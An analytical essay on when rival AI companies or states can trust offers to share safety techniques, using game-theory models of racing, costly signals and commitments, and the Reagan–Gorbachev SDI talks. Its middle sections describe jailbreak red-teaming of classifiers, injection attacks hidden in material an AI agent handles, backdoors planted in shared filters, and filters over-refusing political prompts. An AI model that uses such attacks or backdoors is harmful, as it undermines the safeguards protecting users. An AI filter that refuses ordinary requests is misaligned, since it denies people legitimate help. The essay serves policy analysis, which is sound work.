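# When can a rival believe an offer to share AI safety techniques?

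## What is offered, and what there is to doubt

AI safety techniques are methods, tools and practices for making an AI system less likely to cause harm, by accident or through misuse. The companies that build the most capable systems compete with one another, as do the United States and China, but companies and governments sometimes offer these techniques to their rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that "technical safety innovations, once published, could be adopted by other companies", part of what he calls a race to the top. In November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

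Both remarks leave open what would be shared and why the other side should trust it. A Chinese official might recall that Bessent talked in May of putting "US best practices, US values" into AI models and rolling them out to the world, as reported in AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. In any such offer, the giver is the party that holds the technique, and the receiver is the rival it is offered to.

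### The techniques and the forms they travel in

Much safety work consists of testing. To find out whether a new model could, for example, guide a novice through making a pathogen, a developer has specialists give it questions and tasks and see how far it gets. The specialists also attack the model, which is called red teaming, by looking for jailbreaks, prompts that trick it into answering what it should refuse. Good testing depends on elicitation, or getting the best performance out of a model, because a model that fails under clumsy questioning may succeed for a more skilled user.

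A misuse filter runs while the model is in use. It is normally a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts text into harmful and harmless. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* compares it to an email spam filter. Alignment training changes the model itself, so that it declines harmful requests even without a filter. OpenAI says in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that it teaches its main models its written safety rules directly, so that they reason about those rules when a request comes in.

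Interpretability research tries to read a model's internal calculations to learn what it is doing, rather than judging it by its answers alone. Monitoring means watching a system after release for signs of abuse. For example, Anthropic's nuclear filter wrongly flagged conversations about Middle East news, but a further step, which examines several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. Security practice protects the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), an overview of safeguards in biology, notes that fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) has already removed the protections from openly released models and restored hazardous information about pandemic agents.

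Developers layer these techniques because each one sometimes fails. A technique is easier to share if it can be separated from the model it protects. A developer can copy a test or a filter and send it on its own. Alignment training changes the model itself, so a developer can share the training method but not the result, unless it hands over the model. Security is even harder to share. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) argue in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that a company must keep its specific security measures confidential, though rivals could work out common standards.

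The simplest thing to share is an idea, written up in a public paper. Code is more substantial. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Inspect, testing software from the UK's AI Safety Institute, which a network of national institutes used in a joint trial alongside a Singaporean tool called Moonshot. Data can mean test questions or labelled examples. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the country's nuclear weapons, gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate talk of weapons development from talk of energy or medicine, and kept the list's classification level low enough to share. A trained model is a finished product. In October 2025, OpenAI released two, the gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers, for anyone to download and alter.

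One side can also offer hands-on help, with its engineers working beside the other's. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, an account of its work with two government testing bodies, concludes that such partnerships do best when the technical teams work closely together. Those bodies were not Anthropic's competitors, which makes working closely much easier.

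### Company A, company B and a classifier

Suppose that company A, which has the most capable models, offers its rival B a classifier that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built a similar filter covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team wrote plain-language rules about what to allow and what to forbid. A language model that had not been trained to refuse requests then used those rules to write many example requests and answers, some harmful and some harmless. The team created more examples by translating these, rewording them and putting them inside known jailbreaks, then trained language models to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones. One classifier checks what the user types, and another checks the answer as it is generated and can stop it midway.

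Anthropic invited 405 people to break an early version and offered up to $15,000. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, none had got it to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives. That version refused far more requests than later ones. An improved version, with rules about chemical weapons, blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

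A's offer is credible if B has good reason to expect that A will carry it out as described and that it will not harm B. Sincerity depends on what A's managers intend, which B cannot see. An insincere A could write the same letter, so B may disbelieve an honest offer through no fault of A's. An offer can also be credible without being sincere. If A has already given the classifier to a third party that will release it on a fixed date, B can count on getting it whatever A's managers want. A credible offer may also not be useful. If A offered B a copy of a paper that is already public, B would believe the offer but gain nothing from it.

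### Five doubts

Five things about the offer can be in doubt: whether A will deliver, whether the package is complete and works, whether it is harmless to B, whether A can legally share it, and whether B will use it as agreed.

Delivery depends partly on how precisely A has described the gift. When Anthropic announced its nuclear filter, it promised to share "our approach" with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading AI companies. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the plan in much the same words. An approach could be a working classifier or a set of slides. Because the promise is so vague, it would be hard to break, and B could rely on it for little.

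Completeness is harder to judge, because givers can have legitimate reasons for leaving things out. Sharma and colleagues state in a footnote that they omit certain details to keep their system secure. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a version of an internal document, redacted to remove proprietary information and material that could help attackers. B would find it very hard to tell such omissions from ones A made to keep its lead.

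The package may also be out of date. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two classes of attack that got past Anthropic's earlier design. A rival that had copied that design from the 2025 paper would have copied its weaknesses too. The replacement flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, where the old one had refused 0.38%, and cost far less to run. If A had sent B the older version in 2026, it would still have met the literal terms of its promise.

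At first, B has little evidence that the classifier works except A's own figures. Anthropic's nuclear filter caught 94.8% of weapons queries with no false alarms when tested on invented prompts, but it later raised false alarms over Middle Eastern news with real users. Meta claimed a 98% refusal rate on bioweapons requests for its Muse Spark model, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026), but an outsider who has not seen the questions can learn little from that number. Even an accurate figure may not hold when B uses the classifier. In one of the experiments in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3, a filter that Meta released openly, flagged 85% of violations in a curated set of harmful content. With about the same rate of false alarms, it flagged only 54% of attacks that hide instructions to an AI agent in the material the agent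 handles. If A sells a chatbot and B sells agents, B will misjudge the classifier by relying on A's test results, even if A reports them honestly.

A classifier that works can still harm its receiver. Its maker may have planted a backdoor, a hidden weakness that only the maker knows how to use. Bucknall and colleagues count backdoors among the risks when rivals build things together. A classifier can also do harm that its maker did not intend. The instructions printed in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) list "Politically Sensitive Topics" among the categories of unsafe content for Qwen3Guard, a filter from the Chinese company Alibaba. In *TWGuard* (2026), a study of filters for Taiwanese users, Qwen3Guard raised 21 false alarms, 18 of which involved politics. One flagged prompt was a request for a neutral analysis of the war in Ukraine in the role of Taiwan's president. This looks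 like an honest mismatch rather than sabotage, since the filter's categories reflect its maker's idea of harm. B could still lose business, because customers who get too many refusals can switch to A.

What A may legally send depends on who B is and what the package contains. Bucknall and colleagues mention the US Commerce Control List, which lists items under export control, including encryption software. If A and B are both American firms, competition law is the more likely obstacle. A legal restriction can prevent A from keeping a promise it made in good faith, and B may learn of the restriction only after making plans that depend on the gift.

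A's worry is whether B will use the classifier as agreed. A classifier gives each text a score, and its operator decides how high the score must be before the system blocks the text. B could set that threshold so high that the system blocks almost nothing, and still announce that it had installed A's classifier. OpenAI lets users of its free classifiers decide "how, if at all" to act on the results, which suits an open release but would not satisfy a giver that had asked for something in return. This doubt also adds to the others, because a giver that expects misuse holds some material back, and a receiver that expects this has less reason to believe the package is complete.

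### The idea, the data, the classifier or the engineers

If A publishes only the idea, B can see at once that A has delivered, because B can read the paper. B also writes all the software itself, so A can't hide a backdoor in it. The legal risk is usually smaller too, because everyone else gets the same information. Nearly all of the doubt is about whether the paper is complete enough for B to use. To follow the method, B needs a model that will write harmful examples without refusing, people who know enough biology to draft the rules and check the results, and money for thousands of hours of test attacks. B also has to rediscover whatever A left out. A, meanwhile, can't tell whether B ever built the software.

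The training data would spare B much of that work, and B could inspect the examples one by one. But much of the set is harmful requests with harmful answers, since the classifier that reads outputs has to learn to recognize dangerous answers. Such a collection about biological weapons is hazardous in itself, and B, or anyone who stole it from B, could use it to train a model to answer these questions instead of blocking them. This makes the legal question and A's worry about use much more serious. A may respond by removing the most dangerous examples, which may well be the ones most useful for training the filter.

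Anthropic and the NNSA faced a milder version of this problem. The agency had to keep some information classified and the company had to protect its users' data, so they tested the nuclear filter on hundreds of invented prompts. A could do something similar by sending B only the written rules and having one of B's models write the examples.

B could put the trained classifier to work soonest, and could test it by running its own harmful and harmless requests through it and counting the errors. But B could not read it like a paper or a list of examples, and a good score on B's tests would not rule out a phrase that A knows will get past the classifier. Sharing the classifier could also give B some of A's own technology. Sharma and colleagues made theirs by fine-tuning versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, and A might have done the same with its own model.

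Some parts would not work with B's model. The system that Cunningham and colleagues built saves money with a probe, a small calculation that reads the internal activity of the model it protects. B's model has different internals, so B would have to train a new probe. A could keep the classifier's weights private by running the classifier on its own computers and letting B send text to it, but A would then see what B's customers write and could switch the service off.

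One compromise would be to share a classifier like OpenAI's free ones, which apply rules the user writes. The receiver would then decide what counts as harmful. According to the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, OpenAI trained these classifiers without any additional biological or cybersecurity data. Receiving one would therefore give B little hazardous knowledge, but B would have to write the biology rules itself. B might also get a weaker filter, because a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, as OpenAI acknowledges.

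A team of engineers from A is the best remedy for gaps in the package, because much of what makes a filter work lies outside the filter. In the trial that Sharma and colleagues ran, a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 tokens (fragments of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer, so one participant seemed to have beaten the classifier. An engineer who had seen this happen could warn B about it, but B could not have learned of it from the data or the weights.

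The same closeness exposes each company to the other. A's engineers might see B's unreleased models. B's staff could ask about matters well beyond the filter, and A would struggle to limit what a helpful expert reveals. Lawyers would have to clear months of conversation rather than a single file. B would also find it harder to judge whether A has delivered, since it can count the engineers who arrive but cannot easily tell whether they are holding back.

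## Does the giver gain when its rival becomes safer?

B cannot see what A's managers intend, but it can ask what they would gain by keeping their word. If a bioweapons classifier on B's models also protects A, then A has a selfish reason to send one that works, and B can believe the offer without thinking well of A. The argument runs as follows:

1. An accident at B, or an attack by someone using B's model, would hurt A too.
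2. The classifier makes such an event less likely.
3. A loses less in competition by sharing the classifier than it gains in safety.
4. A therefore has reason to deliver a classifier that works.

### The sharing condition

Let h be A's loss if B has an accident, Δp the fall in the probability of that accident once B has the technique, and c the competitive cost to A of sharing. Sharing pays if

h × Δp > c

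Suppose h is $100 million and the technique cuts the probability of an accident from 10% to 6%. A's expected loss falls by $4 million, so A gains if c is $2 million. But suppose B then moves faster because it feels safer, and the probability rises to 9%. A's expected loss has then fallen by only $1 million, which is less than c. With these numbers, A gains only if the probability ends up below 8%.

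Even that assumes c stays at 2, which is unlikely because a faster B also takes more customers from A. The cost also includes any capability externality, which is the gain in a system's general power that comes with a safety technique.

B has to guess at all three numbers. It can be fairly sure that h is large if the danger is a pandemic, which would spread beyond B's customers. It knows much less about c, because c depends on A's plans. If B's guesses satisfy the condition by a wide margin, B has grounds to expect A to deliver even before A sends a costly signal, an act that an insincere party would not find worth imitating. The condition is less help with the doubt about harm, because A wants B to be safe but wouldn't mind if the classifier also annoyed B's customers.

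A also counts only its own losses. Suppose a pandemic would cause losses of 1,000 to the world but only 100 to A. Cutting its probability from 10% to 9% is then worth 10 to the world and 1 to A. Even if the world's gain far exceeds the cost of sharing, A still has no selfish reason to share. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calls this gap between the world's stake and A's the hazard externality, and treats it as one part of the incentive to race, separate from firms' impatience and the contest for the prize. A government that wants more sharing could therefore pay A part of the difference.

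### Risk compensation

The rise from 6% back to 9% is an example of risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each step less dangerous. *Notes on risk compensation*, an online essay, cites as the classic example Peltzman's 1975 argument that drivers drove more dangerously as cars became safer, largely cancelling out the improvement. The evidence for a large effect is apparently strongest in NASCAR, American stock-car racing, where going slightly faster can decide who wins. The essay also suggests that training AI models on human feedback, which makes them more reliable, may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models. It takes no position on how large the effect is in AI.

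The essay's own model has only one lab, so it shows how compensation can arise without a rival. Let C be the capability the lab chooses, S the safety work that outsiders have done, and k how much better the lab considers life without AI than a catastrophe. If the lab survives, its payoff is C + k. Its chance of survival can be written as e^(−C/S), which falls exponentially as C rises, at a rate that halves when S doubles. The lab then does best by setting C = S − k.

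When k = 1 and S = 2, the lab chooses C = 1 and has a 61% chance of surviving. If outsiders then double S to 4, the lab chooses C = 3, and its chance of surviving falls to 47%. The extra safety work makes a catastrophe more likely, although it raises the lab's expected payoff.

This happens because the lab always gains from more capability. If C could not go above 1, the same doubling of safety work would raise the chance of survival from 61% to 78%. Aviation seems to have gone through both phases. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once flying was common, further safety work made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly.

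So A needs to know whether B is holding back its strongest model because it lacks a filter. If B has already released that model without one, the classifier is a clear gain. If B has kept the model in-house for that reason, the classifier may lead B to release it.

### Racing against a rival

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, model a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, which reflects its talent and money, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and a safer winner is more likely to avoid disaster. Extra teams can make disaster more likely, and so can extra enmity (how much each team minds a rival's victory), especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The teams skimp on safety even though, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall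 Clause* (2021) points out, a disaster leaves every team with a payoff of 0, whichever team causes it.

The result depends on safety slowing teams down. If a shared technique halved this slowdown, differences in skill would matter twice as much relative to corner-cutting, and the danger should fall. Sharing looks good in this model partly because the teams cannot move on to a more dangerous version of the AI.

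In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) give two rival states that option. Each state's knowledge of a technology rises by chance through three levels. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Until the state masters the technology at the top level, the more powerful version is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster. A disaster gives both states −1. Otherwise, the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is the enmity between them. Because e is always less than 1, losing is better than a disaster.

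In one of the draft's examples, e is 0.3 and the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster per attempt. If the powerful version's risk is above about 20%, neither state uses it. Below about 17%, both states deploy it at every stage. A shared technique that cut the risk from 18% to 16% would make each attempt safer but the race as a whole more dangerous, because the danger had been holding the states back. Only a much larger improvement would bring the total risk back down. The shift is this sharp partly because the states have so few versions to choose from, and the draft covers only the least dangerous equilibrium (a pattern of behavior that neither side gains by abandoning alone).

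If e is higher, the states are more willing to deploy the powerful version regardless of the danger, so making it safer is more likely to help. Sharing is therefore more likely to reduce the shared risk between bitter enemies than between mild rivals, but bitter enemies have the least reason to believe each other.

The draft also finds that a capable laggard can be more dangerous than a close competitor when enmity is high. A runner far behind gives up, and one who is level with the leader has a fair chance without cheating, but one who is somewhat behind may be able to win only by cutting corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioral support for this. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, though they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Helping B catch up could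 therefore make B more careful, but it would also increase c, to A's disadvantage.

Trager and four co-authors, including Stafford and Dafoe, describe the safety-performance trade-off as a curve that gives the best performance a developer can reach at each level of safety. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents an interactive version, opens with a scenario in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it. Several years later, the systems on the market are just as risky as before because each company used the safety gain to increase performance and keep up with its rivals.

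This stops when companies reach a performance boundary, where further performance is too expensive to be worth pursuing. From then on, safety improvements reduce risk. Small improvements help most with companies that care little about safety, because those companies are already at the boundary. With more careful companies, only large improvements are sure to help. Modeling Cooperation is much less worried than Stafford and colleagues that sharing could leave the world worse off. It calls this outcome "highly unlikely to apply in practice", because the improvement would have to work at every level of performance and the contest would have to take a particular mathematical form. The more plausible danger is losing most of the benefit, which is enough to stop A from sharing in the worked example.

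*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a newer model, in which two firms watch each other and advance their technology until they choose to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on how advanced the leader is. Once both firms have stopped, the risk ends but the profits continue. Each firm weighs how much further development would raise its profits against the chance of losing everything. If another month would raise all future profits by 2% but carries a 3% risk of disaster, a firm would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. If a shared technique cuts the risk to 1%, the firm prefers to continue whatever its rival does. Both firms then continue until the monthly risk has risen to match the monthly gain, so the technique makes the stopping point safer only if the gain from another month has shrunk by then. This result depends on the risk coming from development itself,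 so it fits an AI system that escapes control during training better than a chatbot that helps a poisoner.

A could try to prevent the rebound by asking for restraint in return. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, also a preliminary draft, work out when a leader would share discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, so the leader has to keep sharing. Paying the laggard to hold back doesn't work, because the leader would stop paying once it was far enough ahead, and the laggard can foresee this. When the rewards for winning are high, a sharing deal is possible only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large.

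In the worked example, restraint by B would keep the probability of an accident at 6%. But the leader in that model stays honest because the discoveries make the laggard stronger. A filter that makes B safer without making it more capable would not give A the same reason to be honest.

### Hard cases

Some accidents hurt only the company that has them. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which developers who ignore safety move faster and save money, but bear the risk themselves. B's accident then does not harm A, so h is 0. If B's customers would switch to A afterwards, h is negative, and A does better by letting the accident happen. Stafford and colleagues mention that aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people as the US military moved rapidly from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, and no enemy had a reason to help prevent those deaths. B should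 likewise be wary if A offers to help with a problem that affects only B, such as a chatbot that embarrasses it.

Even so, few accidents at a large AI company would stay private. Stafford and colleagues give the example of Meta, which they say knowingly used algorithms that promoted anger-provoking content on Facebook to protect its market share. They argue that this risked bringing regulation on the whole industry. If one company's scandal brings new rules for all of them, h is positive again, though perhaps smaller than c.

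B might also not use the technique. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* (the probability of catastrophe), a forum post, argues that financial incentives may lead reckless labs to reject even convincing safety research. If there is only a 50% chance that B installs A's classifier, the expected benefit in the first version of the worked example halves from 4 to 2, and A only breaks even. A would also lose less if B never opened the package, but B could still learn from it without installing it.

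This is a problem for the safety-performance model, because the careless companies that would benefit most from a small improvement are also the least likely to adopt it. A can make adoption more likely by making the technique cheap to use. For example, a careless rival would be more likely to accept the newer version of Anthropic's classifier than the original, which costs more to use.

A giver that competes on safety has more to lose. If customers choose A because its models are safer, giving B the same protection removes their reason to stay, and c might be 5 rather than 2, which exceeds the benefit of 4. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that sharing methods spares companies redundant work and raises the minimum standard of safety across the industry. It also notes that private companies have an incentive to beat their competitors.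 A higher minimum hurts a company that charges extra for exceeding it. Such a company could sell B the classifier instead of giving it away. The price would offset some of the lost business, and B could withhold payment until it had tested the product.

A loses the most by sharing if it believes that the winner of the race takes everything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe the view that the first country to build AI as capable as humans in every field could use it to dominate the others. If A values winning at 1,000 and sharing lowers its chance of winning by only half a percentage point, A loses 5. They reject this view, arguing that racing increases the danger to the winner too and that getting there first may not bring domination. But the credibility of an offer depends on what the giver believes. They quote the US government's AI Action Plan,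 which calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". A Chinese official who thinks the US means this will assume that the loss c is very high and doubt any American offer that would narrow the lead.

### When knowledge of danger slows a race

A can also slow a race by sharing evidence of danger. A filter makes a model safer to release, but a test for dangerous abilities may show that the model is riskier than its developer thought. In the example from Stafford and colleagues, two states both deploy the powerful version of a technology when they believe it carries a 16% risk of disaster, but both hold back if a test convinces them that the risk is 21%. A has good reason to share such evidence, because a more cautious B is both less dangerous and less of a competitor. B will notice this too, and may suspect A of exaggerating the risk.

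The historical record that Stafford and colleagues describe in their draft is mixed. In 1942, Edward Teller told fellow physicists that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His calculations were flawed, but some worry remained until the Trinity test in 1945, and the physicists went ahead. Stafford and colleagues attribute the decision to build the bomb partly to fear of a German one, although Germany had surrendered two months before the test. By contrast, they note that, as of 2022, major military powers had refrained from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons for fear of terrible mistakes.

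Whether evidence of danger slows two rivals depends on what each expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh open with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

In their model, firms that see each other's decisions at once stop when the danger is high enough. If news of a stop travels too slowly, the firms may race until disaster strikes, and if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop, they always race until it does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that when the winner gains a large advantage, competitors deploy early as if the risk were not there, however large the shared catastrophe. In the simplest case, A is certain that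 B will deploy. A would then face the disaster even if it held back, so the size of the disaster does not affect its decision.

Test results also reveal how capable a model is, which can speed up a race. *Racing to the precipice* reports that the risk increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A could avoid this by giving B the test and letting B keep its scores to itself. But A would still need a way to see whether B had slowed down.

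## Promises, costly signals and binding commitments

B can estimate what A would gain by sharing its classifier, but the estimate depends on plans that only A knows. A can tell B that the offer is genuine, but how much B learns from this depends on what A gives up by saying so and what A would lose by breaking its word.

### Letters, contracts and deposits

Suppose A writes to B, promising to send the classifier by June. The promise is cheap talk, a statement that is as easy to make insincerely as sincerely. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed cheap talk from a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't. They found that the messages can reveal more when the two sides' interests are closer. In a 1996 survey, Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin also argued that cheap talk can be informative. If A tells B which software the classifier needs, B can believe it, because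 A gains nothing if B installs the wrong software. But if A doesn't intend to deliver the classifier, it might well want B to believe the promise, since B might then cancel its own classifier project and wait.

A costly signal is harder for an insincere party to send than for a sincere one. Michael Spence's classic example, from 1973, was education. If a degree takes more effort for less able workers, it may be worth getting only for the more able ones, and employers can then learn something about a worker's ability from it even if the course taught nothing useful. The signal works because the effort or the reward differs between the two kinds of worker. If both were willing to get the degree, employers couldn't use it to tell them apart.

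The political scientist James Fearon divided costly signals into sunk costs, which the sender incurs immediately whatever happens later, and tied hands, where the sender is penalized only if it breaks its word. His standard example, mobilizing troops in a crisis, does some of both, because it costs money at once and also changes what a government would gain by fighting. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply both categories to promises about AI.

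A would sink a cost if it spent $1.5 million adapting the classifier to B's models before B replied. In the earlier example, a sincere A gained $4 million in safety from sharing and lost $2 million in competition, so it would still come out $500,000 ahead. An insincere A that only wanted to delay B's own project would not spend the money if the delay were worth $1 million to it. But if the delay were worth $3 million, both a sincere and an insincere A would spend the money, so B could not tell from the spending whether A was sincere.

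A would tie its hands by signing a contract to pay B $5 million if the classifier had not arrived by June. This costs a sincere A nothing. An insincere A would rather deliver and lose $2 million in competition than pay the penalty. B can therefore expect the classifier either way, but does not learn whether A is sincere. But the contract covers only what a court can check. A judge can see whether a file arrived by June, but would struggle to tell whether A had left out its best training examples.

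Patell and Guest add two more kinds of cost, taken from the political scientist Kai Quek. Installment costs must be paid later whatever the sender does, like the salary of an engineer A has committed to keeping at B's offices. The sender pays reducible costs up front and recovers them through good behavior. For example, A could deposit $5 million with a bank and get it back once B confirmed that the classifier worked. The deposit gives A the same incentive as the penalty, but B doesn't have to sue to collect the money.

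The penalty and the deposit are both commitment devices, arrangements that prevent someone from breaking a promise or penalize them for doing so. Thomas Schelling, who made the idea central to the study of bargaining, wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has to expect a fight. Handing the classifier to a third party for release on a fixed date would bind A in the same way.

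### How much an offer should change B's mind

Suppose B initially thinks there is a 30% chance that A is sincere. It also believes that sincere givers would make an offer like A's 90% of the time and insincere ones 80%, because writing a letter takes almost no effort. Out of 1,000 companies like A, 300 would be sincere, and 270 of those would write. Of the 700 insincere companies, 560 would write. Only 270 of the 830 letters would come from sincere companies, so B's estimate should rise from 30% to about 33%.

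If the offer is costly enough that insincere givers make it only 20% of the time, they send 140 offers instead of 560. B's confidence that A is sincere should then rise to about 66%, since 270 of the 410 offers are sincere. B multiplies its odds that A is sincere by the rate at which sincere givers make the offer divided by the rate at which insincere givers do. This ratio is 1.125 for the letter and 4.5 for the costly offer. Sending the letter again would add almost nothing, because an insincere A would send it again too.

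Whether 66% is enough depends on what B stands to gain or lose by acting on the belief. Suppose B would save $2 million by canceling its own classifier project if A delivers, but lose $3 million if A doesn't. Canceling makes sense only if B is more than 60% sure that A will deliver, so the costly offer would persuade B to cancel but the letter would not. If B's potential loss were 19 times its potential gain, it would need to be more than 95% sure.

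A bad reputation also limits how much a signal can raise B's belief that A is sincere. If B had started at 5%, the same costly offer would raise its belief only to about 19%. B also has to guess how often an insincere A would make such an offer. If B has underestimated what A stands to gain by deceiving it, and the true rate is 60% rather than 20%, the offer should leave B only 39% sure, even from its original starting belief.

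B can also learn from a rival's failure to make a costly offer. If 90% of sincere givers and only 20% of insincere givers would make one, B's estimate of the probability that the rival is sincere should fall from 30% to about 5% when no such offer comes. A company that talks about sharing safety techniques but avoids every costly arrangement can therefore end up less trusted than when it started.

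### Promises to share later

A promise is time-inconsistent if keeping it is in the speaker's interest when it is made but not when it falls due. Suppose A promises in January to share its next classifier in December, expecting the same $4 million gain and $2 million loss as before. By December, the new classifier is far better than anyone else's, and large customers will buy only models that have it, so the loss from sharing has risen to $10 million. A was honest in January, but it would now be $6 million better off breaking its word, and even a $5 million penalty wouldn't stop it. B needs the classifier more than ever, because it is losing those customers. B can foresee this in January and give the promise less weight.

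A's reason to share can also grow. If the classifier has become valuable because AI models have become much more dangerous, an accident at B also threatens A more. The safety gain might rise from $4 million to $12 million, and A would still want to keep its promise. A promise to share later is therefore least reliable when the technique mainly wins customers, and more reliable when it mainly prevents a catastrophe that would also harm A. B may not know in advance which of these the technique will mainly do.

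A could avoid the problem by sharing its classifier now, before its incentives can change. But B would then get only today's version, which would become less effective as attackers found new jailbreaks. A would also lose its bargaining power, because it couldn't take the classifier back if B misused it.

A could instead promise to share when a trigger occurs, such as B's model first giving useful help in a test on biological weapons. OpenAI has made this kind of promise, to assist a competitor that comes close to building highly advanced AI first. A trigger lets A keep its lead until the danger is real, so A is more likely to agree to it. But if A decides whether the trigger has occurred, it can dispute the test results just when it has more to lose by sharing. A calendar date, or the public release of a particular model, is harder to dispute.

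Depositing the classifier with a third party prevents A from later deciding to withhold it. The third party could also run B's test questions through the classifier before release, so B would know what it was going to receive. However, the deposit goes out of date unless A keeps updating it, and A would later have an incentive to break its promise to do so. The contract could require A to deposit each new version as soon as A uses it in its own products, which an auditor could check. The third party would also be a target for thieves, and a government could order it to withhold the classifier. If A and B were states, each would worry about a third party located on the other's territory.

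A could combine these methods by sending the current version now and depositing later ones, so B would have something to inspect while it waited.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defense

In October 1986, President Ronald Reagan offered to share missile defense technology with the Soviet Union, his country's main enemy. His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a research program on shooting down ballistic missiles, partly from space. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, feared that a country with such a defense could strike first and then block the retaliation, and Reagan offered to share it in response. He had already made the offer around the time of the Geneva summit in 1985, and the Nuclear Museum notes that Gorbachev did not find it credible.

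Reagan and Gorbachev discussed sharing strategic defense again in Reykjavik, where American notetakers paraphrased the conversations. According to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for the afternoon of October 11, Reagan proposed that both countries eliminate their offensive ballistic missiles. The United States would immediately sign a treaty committing it to share "the benefits of strategic defense" as the missiles disappeared. Gorbachev replied that he could not take this seriously. The Americans were unwilling to give his country oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or "even milk factories", he said, so sharing high technology would be a second American Revolution. Reagan answered that he would give up the project himself if he thought others would not receive the benefits, and Gorbachev said he didn't think Reagan knew what the project contained.

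Gorbachev treated US export restrictions as evidence about Reagan's offer. A government ready to give away a missile shield would probably sell dairy machinery, so the refusal to sell made the larger promise much harder to believe. The restrictions also cost American companies sales, which made them better evidence of American priorities than anything Reagan could say. A Chinese official could respond to an American offer today in the same way, by pointing to US export controls on AI chips.

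The comparison with milk factories is imperfect, because the United States had a reason to share missile defense that did not apply to dairy equipment. The National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for the next morning's session records Reagan saying that the United States would share the results of its research out of self-interest, because a technology that everyone had would threaten no one. But a shield that only one side had would be worth much more to that side, so his argument would be weakest if the United States was the first to build one that worked.

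The offer was also vague. On Saturday, Reagan talked about sharing benefits. On Sunday morning, he described a binding treaty to share research that showed defensive potential. In the final session, recorded in a third *Memorandum of Conversation* (National Security Archive, 1986), he said the Americans would make the defense available to the Soviets if they wanted it. Research reports, a finished weapons system and protection by an American-run shield are very different offers. Neither of the two draft agreements the Americans presented in that session mentioned sharing.

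The promise was time-inconsistent. Under the last American draft, both sides would have eliminated their ballistic missiles by the end of 1996, after which either could deploy defenses. By then, Reagan would have been out of office for almost eight years, and a successor with a working missile defense would have had to decide whether to hand it over. A treaty would have made refusal harder, but the two governments were already arguing over the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defenses. Reagan accused the Soviets of violating it with a radar station at Krasnoyarsk, and acknowledged a "liberal interpretation" of what it allowed.

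The summit broke down over testing. Gorbachev wanted both sides to keep tests of space-based defenses inside laboratories for ten years. Reagan refused, saying he had promised the American people he would not give up SDI. Gorbachev's restriction would have applied before the United States had a shield, whereas Reagan's promise to share SDI would have mattered only afterward. If Gorbachev had accepted that promise and the Americans had broken it, his country could have lost its ability to retaliate, so he would have needed to be nearly certain they would keep it.

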